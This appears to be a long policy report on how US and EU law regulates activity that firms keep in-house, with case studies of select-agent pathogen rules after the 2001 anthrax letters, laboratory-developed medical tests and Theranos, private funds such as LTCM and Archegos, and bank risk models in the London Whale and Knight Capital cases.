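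Congress responded with a section of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 that required the health department to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. From April 1997, a laboratory had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) before sending or receiving a listed agent, and both parties had to document the shipment. The rule was well suited to orders like Harris's. But a laboratory that had collected its anthrax years earlier, and had no plans to ship it or acquire more, did not have to register.

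This mattered in the autumn of 2001, when somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two senators, killing five people. Scientists soon identified the spores as the Ames strain, which researchers commonly used, but the government had no list of the laboratories that had it. The CDC knew which laboratories had registered for transfers since 1997, but not who was holding older stocks. The law also didn't require laboratories to tell the government which of their staff had access to the bacteria. The FBI had to track down the holders itself and obtain samples from them.

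Congress then extended the rules from transfer to possession in two stages. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that research or another peaceful purpose did not reasonably justify. It also barred certain people, such as fugitives and those with serious criminal convictions, from possessing listed agents. The Act would have covered Harris's vials, but a legitimate laboratory still didn't have to tell the government what it held. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002 added that duty. Existing holders had to notify the government within months, and from 2003 new regulations required registration for possession and use as well as transfer.

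Suppose that a company wants to study plague bacteria with its own money. Under part 73 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, it has to go through roughly these steps:

1. The company checks the list and finds that it includes plague. It appoints a "responsible official" to answer for compliance.
2. The official applies to the CDC, stating which agents the company will hold, where it will keep them and what work it will do. (The Department of Agriculture runs a parallel system for animal and plant diseases.)
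3. The FBI checks the official, the company's owners and each person who will have access to the bacteria against the categories of people whom the law bars.
4. The company writes plans for security, biosafety and emergencies. Federal inspectors can visit before they issue a certificate.
5. With the certificate, the company can order the bacteria, but the CDC must authorise the transfer before the supplier ships them.
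6. From then on the company keeps records of its stock and of everyone who enters the area. It must report any theft, loss or release, and it needs separate approval for some experiments, such as making the bacteria resistant to a drug that doctors rely on.

The company does all this before it has sold anything and without having received federal funding. In 1977 the agencies wanted roughly this kind of control over recombinant DNA, with licensed facilities and registered work. They gained such control 25 years later, but only over a short list of pathogens.

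The main limit of these rules is that they cover only listed pathogens. In 2005, for example, federal scientists and their colleagues rebuilt the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, and the CDC added it to the list that October, after the work was done. The July 2026 policy avoids this problem because it defines dangerous research by its likely outcomes, whichever organism is involved, but it applies only where there is federal funding. A company that uses private money to enhance an unlisted pathogen can therefore fall outside both the rules and the policy.

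### Results and costs

Registration gave the government the list that it lacked in 2001. It is much less clear whether registration would have prevented the attack. The FBI collected more than a thousand samples of the Ames strain, compared them with the spores in the letters, and traced the spores to a flask at the army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland. In 2008 the Justice Department named Bruce Ivins, the scientist responsible for the flask, as the sole attacker. Ivins had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. A National Research Council committee concluded in 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source, but was not enough on its own to prove it.

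If the Justice Department was right, the attacker was an authorised employee of a laboratory that could easily have registered. A register would have helped investigators find the holders of the strain faster, and background checks might have kept out someone with a disqualifying record, but neither measure does much to stop a trusted scientist from misusing his access.

Registration also depends on laboratories knowing what they have. In May 2015 the Defense Department disclosed that Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah, had been sending out live anthrax spores that it believed were dead. Irradiation had not killed all the spores, and follow-up tests did not detect the survivors. The shipments went on for about a decade and reached dozens of laboratories in the United States and abroad. Officials reported no infections. The select agent rules do not cover dead spores, so Dugway had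 sent the material without the controls that apply to live anthrax, and many recipients were not registered to hold it. In 2017 regulators tightened the rules to require laboratories to validate their methods of killing listed agents and to keep records of the results.

The best-known estimate of how the laws affected research is *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias et al., PNAS, 2010). It compared the scientific literature on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws, with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, an unlisted bacterium, as a control. Some of the feared effects did not appear. After 2002 there were more papers and more authors, and research did not become concentrated in a few gatekeeper institutions. But authors came and went faster than in the control field, and each paper on the two pathogens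 took roughly two to five times as much US funding as before.

The rules are not the only likely cause of the fall in papers per dollar. Federal spending on biodefence rose steeply after the anthrax letters, and a field whose funding suddenly grows will probably produce fewer papers for each dollar. Some of the money also went into secure buildings and vaccine development, which produce few papers at first. Guards, background checks and inventories certainly cost money, but a count of papers per dollar cannot separate their effect from that of the spending boom.

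## Why can a laboratory use its own medical test without the review a sold test needs?

A company normally needs FDA review before it can sell a cancer test kit in the United States, but a laboratory that designs its own test for the same cancer can run it on patients without that review. For decades, laboratories could do this because the FDA generally chose not to enforce the requirement against them. In 2025, a federal court ruled that the agency had no authority to require the review.

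FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024), the rule the court struck down, describes a laboratory-developed test as one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. The laboratory must hold a federal certificate for complex testing. This is in-house use in a limited sense. The test stays in the building, but patients' samples come from outside and the results go back to doctors who act on them.

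### A device law written for manufacturers

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 require a company to notify the FDA before it introduces a new device into interstate commerce "for commercial distribution", and the riskiest devices need full approval. The FDA's regulations define commercial distribution as the distribution of a device held or offered for sale, and exclude transfers within the same company. A laboratory that mixes its own chemicals and runs the test itself doesn't distribute anything in the ordinary sense.

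The FDA held that a test is a device no matter who makes it, but it did not say so clearly until the 1990s. Even then, it generally did not enforce its device rules on in-house tests. Laboratories did not have to register their tests, report harm to the agency or follow its manufacturing standards. The FDA says this discretion "developed as a matter of practice". In 1976, most in-house tests were made in small volumes for local patients, often for rare diseases. Specialists ran them by hand, and the patient's own doctors usually worked in the same institution.

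Those conditions no longer hold for many tests. Large laboratory companies now advertise their tests nationally and run samples from all over the country in one building. Because the test itself never leaves the laboratory, it keeps its in-house status even when it serves the whole country. Drug law has no equivalent exception, since a company needs federal clearance to try an experimental drug on volunteers even if it never sells the drug.

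### What the laboratory law checks

In-house tests are still subject to the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing* (Sundling, 2026) traces the law to negligent practices in the 1970s and 1980s, when overworked laboratories missed diagnoses on Pap tests, which screen for cervical cancer. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programmes, certifies laboratories and has them inspected about every two years. Inspectors check staff qualifications and quality control. Laboratories must also undergo proficiency testing, in which they analyse samples whose contents an outside body already knows.

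CLIA requires a laboratory to establish how accurate and repeatable its own test is before reporting results, but not to show that the results are relevant to the patient's health. A laboratory can comply with a test that detects a gene variant correctly every time, even if the variant has nothing to do with the disease.

CLIA also checks laboratories one at a time, which makes a fault common to many tests hard to spot. The FDA cites biotin, a vitamin that people take in high doses as a supplement. Reports from several manufacturers showed that biotin was distorting the results of certain blood tests, and the agency had the affected tests in its database redesigned. In-house tests were not in the database, so the agency could not tell which of them had the same fault. It thinks some laboratories may still be reporting wrong results because of biotin.

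### Theranos

Theranos, a Californian company founded by Elizabeth Holmes, claimed it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. It began testing customers of the Walgreens pharmacy chain in 2013. Theranos kept its analyser, the Edison, in its own laboratory, so it treated the Edison's tests as laboratory-developed and offered them without FDA review. It ran many other tests on commercial machines it had altered to take tiny samples, and an altered test also counts as laboratory-developed.

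The FDA could, however, regulate the small tubes that held the blood. Theranos was shipping them between states, and in 2015 FDA inspectors classed them as an uncleared medical device. The company then stopped using them for all but one test. The analyser that produced the results never left the laboratory and raised no such problem.

CLIA inspectors found much more in autumn 2015, after a former employee complained to CMS that September. A state inspector had visited in 2013 but, according to John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed Theranos, never saw the room with the Edisons. The 2015 inspection found that 29% of the quality checks on the company's devices in October 2014 had fallen outside the company's own limits. The laboratory had also reported results of a clotting test, which doctors use to set doses of a blood thinner, without acceptable quality control. CMS declared "immediate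 jeopardy to patient health and safety". Theranos voided all the Edison's results from 2014 and 2015, and CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate in July 2016.

Regulators did catch Theranos under the laboratory law, which is a fair point in defense of the existing system. But they did so two years after the company began testing the public, and after an insider complained. A company willing to mislead one regulator might have misled the FDA too, but FDA review would at least have required Theranos to produce data on the Edison before using it on patients.

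### The FDA tries to end the exception

By then the FDA was trying to change its policy. In October 2014 it published draft guidance that would have phased in its requirements over nine years, starting with the riskiest tests. Laboratories objected that the agency was imposing major new duties without a formal rule, and the FDA shelved the guidance after the 2016 election. Congress then considered the VALID Act, a bill to put kits and in-house tests under one system, but left it out of the December 2022 spending law.

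The FDA issued the final rule on its own in May 2024. The rule added a few words to the regulatory definition of a diagnostic product so that it would cover tests "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". McCarter & English's *FDA Expands Oversight to Laboratory Tests in Hospitals*, a law firm's note, describes a five-stage phase-in over four years. Laboratories would have started reporting harm in May 2025. Registration, labelling and quality standards would have come next, followed by review before use, from November 2027 for high-risk tests and May 2028 for others. The agency planned to spare most tests already in use from that review, and some tests for patients with no alternative.

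The FDA's central estimate was that the change would cost $1.29 billion a year and bring $3.51 billion in benefits, mostly by preventing harm from faulty tests. But the agency's estimates ranged as high as $3.56 billion for costs and as low as $0.99 billion for benefits, so the rule might have cost more than it was worth.

Two laboratory associations sued, and on 31 March 2025 Judge Sean Jordan of the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas annulled the rule. Jordan reasoned that the statute defines a device as an instrument, a machine or a similar "article", which means a physical object. A laboratory-developed test falls outside that definition because it is a professional service in which trained staff use such objects to produce information. The chemicals and machines that manufacturers sell to laboratories are still devices. Jordan also noted that Congress had given laboratories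 their own statute in 1988 and put a different agency in charge of it. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so the FDA's long-held view of its own powers carried little weight.

The FDA did not appeal. On 19 September 2025 it restored the regulation's old wording (FDA, *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur*, 2025). AABB, an association of blood banks and transfusion services that had opposed the rule, argues in *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025) that the rule could have burdened laboratories financially and compromised patient care.

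The FDA ended up in a weaker position than it held before 2024, when it could at least threaten to act against a particularly bad in-house test, and sometimes did. Any laboratory it threatens now can cite the district court's reasoning, although that reasoning does not bind other courts.

CLIA's requirements may also become looser. CMS asked for comments on its laboratory regulations in 2026, and Sundling, a pathologist who wants them strengthened, reports that a deregulatory proposal is expected. The Association for Molecular Pathology (2026), one of the groups that sued, told CMS that CLIA, accreditation and professional licensing together had produced safe and effective testing.

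Hospitals that build their own AI models raise a similar question. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, a trade news report, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He thinks these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated.

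### How reliable are in-house tests?

In November 2015 the FDA published 20 case studies of in-house tests that it said had harmed patients or might have done so. One was OvaSure, a blood test for ovarian cancer whose false alarms could have led women to have healthy ovaries removed. Another test detected a variant of the KIF6 gene. The variant was supposed to predict heart disease and show who would benefit from statins, but large studies found no such link. In 2011 the FDA declined to approve a kit version of the test from Celera, whose laboratory business was already offering the test to patients. The agency could keep the kit off the market, but under its own policy it did not act against the laboratory.

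Association for Molecular Pathology's *Facts FDA Ignored* (2015) disputed the report case by case and argued that the FDA needed more complete scientific evidence to justify regulation. Progress Educational Trust's *FDA concerned over lab test loophole* reports that some members of Congress also criticised the agency for finding only 20 examples. The FDA concedes that there is no reliable inventory of the tests in use, so although the case studies show that in-house tests can do harm, they cannot show how often.

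The best evidence for the laboratories' case comes from Kim and colleagues' *Comparison of Laboratory Developed Tests and FDA Approved Assays* (*JAMA Oncology*, 2018), which analyzed 6,897 proficiency-testing results for BRAF, EGFR and KRAS, three genes whose mutations help doctors choose a cancer drug. In-house and FDA-approved tests were both more than 97% accurate overall, and neither kind was consistently better at detecting particular mutations. *Performance Comparison of Different Analytic Methods*, a follow-up on the same results, found that laboratories that named no commercial kit gave acceptable answers in 1,123 of 1,160 cases, or 96.8%. Three of the 26 commercial kits scored 95% or lower.

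This is good evidence that competent laboratories can measure well-known genes accurately without FDA review. It is less relevant to tests like the one for KIF6, where the problem was what the gene meant for patients' health. Doctors already knew why BRAF, EGFR and KRAS mattered, partly because drug trials had shown it. Proficiency samples are also an easier test than daily practice, because laboratories know their results will be graded.

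Kim and colleagues also found that more than 60% of laboratories using an approved kit had changed the procedure, for example to accept other types of sample. Each change turned the kit into a laboratory-developed test. Many patients whose doctors ordered an approved test therefore got a version that the FDA had never reviewed, and on these figures it worked about as well as the approved version.

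### The testing delay of February 2020

The drawbacks of requiring permission became obvious early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The FDA's enforcement discretion for in-house tests had never covered tests for declared emergencies. After the health secretary opened the way for emergency authorisations on 4 February 2020, a hospital laboratory needed one before it could use its own coronavirus test on patients. The same laboratory could have introduced an in-house test for an ordinary respiratory virus without permission.

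At first, the only authorised test came from the CDC. Within days, many state laboratories found that one of its components gave faulty results. Some university laboratories had working tests of their own but had to apply to the FDA before using them. On 29 February, after 25 days, the FDA let qualified laboratories begin testing once they had checked their tests themselves, provided they applied for authorisation soon afterwards.

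The authorisation rule and the faulty kits both contributed to the delay, and the kits would have done less damage if others had been available. The FDA had reason to be cautious. Its officials later reported that 82 of the first 125 applications from laboratories for molecular COVID-19 tests had problems with design or validation. But an imperfect test may be better than none when a virus is spreading undetected, and the FDA's review had not prevented the one test it had authorised from failing.

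### Europe's conditional exemption

The EU's 2017 regulation on in vitro diagnostics avoids the American argument over whether an in-house test is a device. A test that a health institution both makes and uses counts as having been put into service, so the regulation covers it. Article 5(5) then exempts the institution from most of a commercial manufacturer's duties, including outside review, if it meets certain conditions.

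The test must satisfy the same general safety and performance requirements as a commercial one. The institution may not transfer the test to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale. The institution also needs a quality management system and a laboratory that meets recognised standards. It must publish a declaration identifying the test, review how the test performs in use and correct any faults. National authorities can inspect the institution and ask for its documents. Under the strictest condition, the institution must justify why no equivalent test on the market would meet its patients' needs equally well.

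These conditions would have made Theranos's business difficult in Europe, because most of its tests were routine blood tests that other companies already sold. The published declarations would also help with a problem like biotin, because a regulator could use them to find out who was running an affected test. But nobody has to check an institution's evidence before it tests its first patient, so a laboratory that believed in a test like the one for KIF6 could probably still introduce it.

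The no-equivalent condition could also burden good laboratories. A hospital that alters a commercial kit generally counts as having made its own test. If European laboratories alter kits as often as the American ones in Kim's data, many will have to justify tests that already work well. EU lawmakers have postponed this condition until 31 December 2030, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the rules for in-house tests.

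## What did financial rules miss when traders had no public customers?

US investment law exempts many firms that trade only for themselves or for a few wealthy investors. Two such firms borrowed so heavily that their troubles spread to the banks that dealt with them. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund, nearly defaulted in 1998, and Archegos Capital Management, which invested one man's fortune, defaulted in 2021. Between the two cases, Congress removed the exemption that LTCM's managers could have used but kept firms like Archegos exempt.

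### Investors, clients and customers

The Investment Company Act of 1940 covers companies whose main business is investing or trading in securities. A mutual fund, which pools the savings of ordinary people, must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), disclose its investments and limit its borrowing. A hedge fund is in the same business but can avoid these duties through either of two exclusions. Section 3(c)(1) excludes funds with no more than 100 owners. Section 3(c)(7), which Congress added in 1996, allows more owners if they are all "qualified purchasers", such as individuals with at least $5 million in investments. A fund that uses either exclusion may not offer its securities to the public.

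The fund's manager had a separate exemption under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. Advisers did not have to register if they had served fewer than 15 clients in the past year, did not present themselves to the public as advisers and did not advise a registered fund. The SEC counted each fund as one client, however many people had invested in it. In *Goldstein v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2006), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit observed that even the largest managers usually ran fewer than 15 funds.

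Securities dealers also have to register, and the SEC requires them to hold capital against losses. The law defines a dealer as someone who buys and sells securities as part of a regular business. A firm that trades only for its own account and does not carry on a public securities business counts as a trader and is exempt. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) reports that hedge funds typically relied on this distinction too. The report came from the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the Treasury and the main financial regulators.

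Congress excluded some private funds from the Investment Company Act because it reasoned that a small group of investors, or a wealthy and experienced one, did not need the same protection as the public. That reasoning suits a law about how funds treat their investors. But the Working Group pointed out that the Act was generally not concerned with a fund's effects on markets, so the exclusions did not account for how much damage a private fund could do to anyone else.

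### Long-Term Capital Management

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) opened in Connecticut in 1994, with several famous traders and financial economists among its partners. It bet mainly that the prices of related securities would move closer together. For example, if risky bonds were unusually cheap compared with safe ones, the fund would buy the risky bonds and sell the safe ones. Each trade earned little, so LTCM borrowed heavily to increase its profits. After fees, it returned about 40% in both 1995 and 1996.

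At the end of 1997 the fund gave $2.7 billion back to its investors. That left it with $4.8 billion of capital, but it apparently did not reduce its positions. By 31 August 1998 it had more than $125 billion in assets, or over 25 times its capital at the start of the year. Its capital had by then fallen to $2.3 billion, which put the ratio above 50. It also held derivatives with a face value of more than $1.4 trillion, over half of it in swaps. (Face value is the sum used to calculate payments, and is usually far larger than the amount at risk.)

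On 17 August Russia devalued the rouble and suspended payments on some of its debt. Investors around the world sold risky assets and bought safe ones, so the price gaps that LTCM expected to narrow grew wider. The fund lost $1.8 billion that month. Its positions were too large to sell quickly, and the firms it traded with demanded as much collateral as they could get.

By late September LTCM was days from default. It estimated that its 17 largest counterparties, the firms on the other side of its trades, could lose a total of $3 billion to $5 billion. On 23 September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted talks at which 14 firms agreed to put about $3.6 billion into the fund in return for 90% of it. The firms used their own money because they expected to lose more if LTCM failed.

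Regulators did have some information. LTCM reported to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission because it traded futures, and futures law had no general exemption for private funds. But those reports were annual and generally gave no detail about off-exchange trades. The largest securities firms also gave the SEC quarterly lists of their 20 biggest derivatives exposures, but no hedge fund appeared on them because the firms held collateral against what the funds owed at current prices. *Long-Term Capital Management*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that regulators had focused on individual firms and markets and had failed to address the connections between them.

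A mutual fund could not have borrowed on this scale, since in practice its debt may not exceed a third of its assets. But other kinds of regulation were much less strict about borrowing. At the end of 1998, the five largest US investment banks, which had SEC-regulated brokers, held assets averaging 27 times their capital. Registering LTCM would therefore have made little difference unless registration came with a debt limit.

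### From counting clients to counting assets

The Working Group wanted hedge funds to publish more about their finances and wanted banks to lend more carefully. It did not recommend regulating the funds directly, partly because they might move offshore, and it thought registering their managers was the wrong way to monitor the funds. Congress did not pass the disclosure law the group requested.

In December 2004, over the dissent of two commissioners, the SEC adopted a rule that required most hedge fund managers to register. If a fund let investors withdraw their money within two years, its manager generally had to count each investor as a client, which took most managers past the 14-client limit for staying unregistered. Registration would have let the SEC inspect their records, though the rule did not limit borrowing. LTCM had prompted the push for regulation, but by 2004 the SEC was also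 worried about fraud and about the growing sums that pension funds and charities had invested in hedge funds.

Phillip Goldstein, a hedge fund manager, challenged the rule, and the D.C. Circuit struck it down in June 2006. The court reasoned that an adviser advises the fund, while the fund's investors are "completely passive" and receive no personal advice. The SEC had taken the same view as recently as 1997. According to the law firm Davis Polk's newsletter, *Investment Management Regulatory Update* (2006), the SEC announced in August that it would not ask the full court to rehear the case.

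Congress closed the gap only after the financial crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 replaced the 15-client exemption with narrower ones, including one for managers who advise only private funds and have less than $150 million under management in the United States. For most hedge fund managers, registration now depended on how much money they managed. Larger managers also had to report their funds' borrowing and main counterparties confidentially to the SEC.

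The Act excluded family offices, which manage the wealth of a single family. Under the SEC's 2011 definition, a family office may serve only family clients (a term that includes some senior employees), must be owned by those clients and controlled by the family, and may not present itself to the public as an adviser. The definition has no upper limit on size. A family has little need for the SEC to protect it from its own investment office, but banks that lend to the office have a greater need for protection.

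### Archegos

Bill Hwang ran a hedge fund firm called Tiger Asia until 2012, when it pleaded guilty to wire fraud and settled insider-trading allegations. Tiger Asia then returned its outside investors' money and became Archegos, a family office with about $500 million, according to Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which came from an investigation the bank's board commissioned from a law firm.

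Archegos came to rely on total return swaps. Suppose a client wants to bet on $25,000 worth of a company's shares. The client gives a bank a $5,000 deposit, called margin. If the shares rise, the bank pays the client the increase, and if they fall, the client pays the bank the loss. The client also pays interest. The client gains and loses like a shareholder but doesn't own the shares, which the bank usually buys to cover its side of the bet.

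US law normally requires investors to disclose a stake of more than 5% in a listed company, and large investment managers to publish their shareholdings every quarter. Both duties depend on owning or controlling the shares, whether or not the investor has any customers. Archegos used total return swaps, which were exempt from public reporting, so other investors could not see what it was doing. Through Credit Suisse alone, one of its positions was equivalent to more than 8% of a company's freely traded shares. As a family office, Archegos also did not have to file the confidential report on borrowing that Dodd-Frank had introduced for hedge funds. Filing it would have informed regulators but not the banks.

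In 2019 Credit Suisse cut Archegos's standard margin on swaps from an average of about 20% to 7.5%, after Archegos said another bank was charging less. The margin was a deposit fixed in dollars for each swap, so it shrank as a share of the position when prices rose. By September 2020 the average margin was 5.9%.

In the week of 22 March 2021, shares of ViacomCBS, Archegos's largest holding, fell sharply, and Archegos's banks demanded more margin. Archegos told them on 25 March that it had $120 billion of positions and only $9 billion to $10 billion of its own money left. It asked them to wait while it sold its positions, but they refused, and Credit Suisse declared it in default the next morning. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion, far more than its Wall Street counterparts, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos*.

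### The dealer rule of 2024

The SEC next tried to move the line between dealers and traders. Under a rule it adopted in February 2024, a firm could count as a dealer, even without customers, if it regularly offered to both buy and sell a security at close to the best available prices, or if it earned its money mainly from the difference between buying and selling prices. The rule would have covered many firms that trade for their own accounts, including private funds, as JD Supra's *Federal Court Vacates SEC’s Expanded Dealer Definition* notes. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal District Court Vacates the Security and Exchange Commission's Expanded Dealer Rule* reports that many observers thought the definition was so broad that the Federal Reserve would have had to register without an exemption.

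Associations of fund managers and cryptocurrency firms sued in Texas, and Judge Reed O'Connor struck down the rule on 21 November 2024. Latham & Watkins' *SEC Withdraws Appeal of Court Decision to Vacate Its Dealer Rules* (2025) quotes the main reason, that Congress had defined "dealer" on the understanding that "dealers have customers". The SEC appealed on 17 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and withdrew the appeal on 19 February. AIMA (2025), a hedge fund association and plaintiff, welcomed the withdrawal and repeated that its members' funds have no customers.

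The old distinction therefore stands, though courts have not applied it consistently. In *SEC v. Almagarby* (early 2024), a federal appeals court in Atlanta upheld a finding that a man who bought and quickly resold penny stocks for himself was an unregistered dealer. *SEC's Dealer Rule Vacated*, a note by the law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel that cites the case, also raises the possibility that some funds' trading counterparties could count as customers.

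The rule probably would not have caught Archegos, which mostly bought shares and held them. The rule's defeat matters more as evidence of the limits on the SEC's powers. The agency has lost twice after trying to extend an old statute by redefining one of its terms, first "client" and then "dealer", much as the FDA lost over the word "device". In June 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, also struck down rules that would have required private fund advisers to give their investors detailed disclosures (Law360's *National Association of Private Fund Managers et al*).

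Reporting rules tied to a type of trade have done slightly better. Free Writings' *Fifth Circuit Remands SEC Securities Lending and Short Sale Rules* (2025) describes a case about two SEC rules, one on securities loans and the other on short positions, which are bets that a price will fall. The court found that the SEC had failed to consider the rules' combined economic impact and ordered it to do so, but left both in place. Neither rule would have revealed Archegos's main positions, which were bets that prices would rise.

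### Could the lenders protect themselves?

According to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, no lender or investor provided an effective check on LTCM as a whole. Yet one argument for the exemptions is that the professionals who deal with such firms can demand information, ask for collateral or walk away. LTCM's lenders, which were among the largest banks in the world, did limit their individual dealings with the fund. But they accepted financial statements that revealed little about its risks, because its partners were famous and its business was profitable.

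Credit Suisse had much better information and still failed to act on it. In August 2020 the bank estimated that it could lose nearly $530 million if Archegos defaulted, against a limit of $20 million. Many staff distrusted the estimate because the bank had recently changed its method. Archegos was also far over a second limit, based on a simulated market crash, so the bank switched to a milder simulation, but Archegos exceeded the limit under that one too.

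In February 2021, Credit Suisse's engineers calculated that Archegos would have to post another $3 billion if its swaps were subject to the margin rules the bank already applied to its ordinary share portfolio. The head of the unit responsible, who had come from sales and had never worked in risk management, asked for a less demanding proposal. The revised proposal required about $1.3 billion, and Archegos ignored it. Between 11 and 19 March, Credit Suisse returned $2.4 billion of collateral to Archegos.

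One of Credit Suisse's analysts worried that Archegos held the same positions at other banks, but the bank never found out how large they were. In 2024 a New York jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation, in a case that included lies to the banks. Regulators may also have had some warning. The commentary *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* points out that US swap dealers had to file quarterly risk reports with them, a duty that the bank's own investigation did not discuss.

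The argument about professionals partly holds up. Other banks lost much less on Archegos than Credit Suisse did, and LTCM's lenders paid for the rescue themselves. But a lender has little reason to protect anyone else. People who bought ViacomCBS shares while Archegos was driving up the price had no way to ask it for collateral. The many firms that might have suffered if LTCM had defaulted in an already panicked market had no way to ask LTCM for collateral either. How much they would have suffered is uncertain, and the Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* notes that economists disagree about whether this kind of chain reaction exists.

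Finance is only a loose parallel for technology that a company keeps in-house. The private activity at LTCM and Archegos was trading, and LTCM was investing other people's money as well as its partners' own. Each trade also had another firm on the other side, so the harm spread mainly through contracts, and regulators could have looked for it in the banks' records. There was no equivalent at Fayetteville Works, because the people of Wilmington had no contract entitling them to ask what the plant was putting in the river.

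## Did rules that covered in-house financial models prevent losses?

Finance also has rules for software that a firm builds only for itself. From 2011, US bank supervisors expected banks to check the models they used internally, and the SEC required brokers to put limits on the systems that send orders to stock exchanges. Both sets of rules were in force in 2012, when a faulty risk model helped JPMorgan Chase lose about $6.2 billion and a faulty order system cost Knight Capital about $460 million in 45 minutes. The rules gave regulators records to examine and grounds for penalties, but they relied on firms to test their own software, which both firms did badly.

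### The 2011 guidance on model risk

Banks use models to decide whom to lend to, what their holdings are worth and how much they could lose. They rarely sell these models. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance, usually called SR 11-7, on the harm that wrong or misused models can do.

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A method that relies on expert opinion also counts, as long as it produces numbers.

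A model can meet this definition without being sold, and some of the expectations apply even before a bank uses a model. Banks should keep an inventory of their models, including models in development and recently retired ones. People who neither built the model nor use it should generally validate it, which means checking whether it works as intended. Once the model is in use, the bank should compare its estimates with what actually happened and review it at least once a year. The same standards apply to models a bank buys.

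The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who have the skill to find a model's faults and enough influence to get them fixed. Those people can all be the bank's own employees. Separate capital rules require a supervisor's approval for some models, but under SR 11-7 a bank could approve its own models. Examiners could then criticise the bank if its checks fell short.

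### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits, some of them federally insured. Its London traders ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, in effect bets on whether companies would repay their debts. One trader's positions were so large that others in the market called him the London Whale.

The trouble began in late 2011, when senior managers told the office to cut its risk-weighted assets, a measure that helps determine how much capital a bank must hold. The traders estimated that selling enough of the portfolio would cost $400 million to $516 million, so they bought offsetting positions instead. The portfolio's face value tripled from about $51 billion to about $157 billion between January and March 2012, according to *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2013), a letter to bank regulators from the chair of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental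 Affairs Committee's investigations subcommittee.

The bank measured risk with value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose in a day in ordinary markets, at 95% or 99% confidence. In January the office exceeded its VaR limit, which pushed the whole bank over its limit too. The bank temporarily raised the limits. At the end of the month it switched to a new model that halved the office's VaR, from $132 million to $66 million. The office was then back under its limit and could keep buying.

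A separate model review group at the bank had approved the new model after the kind of review that SR 11-7 describes, but the bank's own task force later found that review inadequate. The analyst who built the model had never built a VaR model. Staff ran it by copying and pasting data from one spreadsheet to another. The reviewers had asked the office to automate this process but approved the model without waiting for the change, which the office never made.

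Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported that one of the spreadsheets also contained a wrong formula, which lowered the office's VaR. To calculate the relative change in a rate, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. Because the sum is twice the average, the formula halved every calculated change and made the market look much calmer than it was.

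In April the bank told investors that the office's average VaR for the first quarter was $67 million. In May it went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million.

A better VaR model might not have prevented the losses, because the bank already had an accurate warning from a second model, which estimated how much the office could lose over a year in very bad markets. At the end of February this estimate jumped to $6.3 billion, and a senior risk manager in the office dismissed it as "garbage". By December the losses had passed $6.2 billion. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs argues that the warning came early enough to prevent the very large trades of late March.

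The supervisor also had warnings. According to the subcommittee's full report, the bank told the OCC in routine reports that the office had broken its limits and that a new model would soon reduce its VaR, but the OCC did not follow up. In January the bank also told the OCC that it planned to shrink the portfolio, but the portfolio then grew. The bank left the office's results out of some standard reports, and the OCC did not ask for the missing data until newspapers wrote about the trades in April. The OCC failed to act sooner despite having examiners inside the bank with broad legal powers to see its records.

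In January 2013 JPMorgan Chase agreed to orders from the Federal Reserve and the OCC to fix its controls, and that September it agreed to pay about $920 million to American and British regulators. The bank still made a record profit in 2012, and no depositor lost money. SR 11-7 was less than a year old when the bank approved the model, so this is a somewhat harsh test of the guidance. But the guidance relied on reviewers being willing to delay a model their bank's traders wanted, and JPMorgan's reviewers were unwilling to do that.

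The subcommittee's chair, Carl Levin, wanted regulators to promote standard risk and capital models and give banks less freedom to design their own. A bank cannot easily adjust a standard model to lower its estimate of risk or required capital. But if every bank uses the same model, they will all miss the same risks.

### Knight Capital and the market access rule

The SEC took a different approach to trading software. It adopted the market access rule in 2010, partly because some brokers were letting customers send orders straight to exchanges without checks. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's note, explains that brokers with direct access to a market need controls for erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. Because market access triggers the rule, a broker that trades only for itself, with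 software it wrote, has the same duties as one that serves customers.

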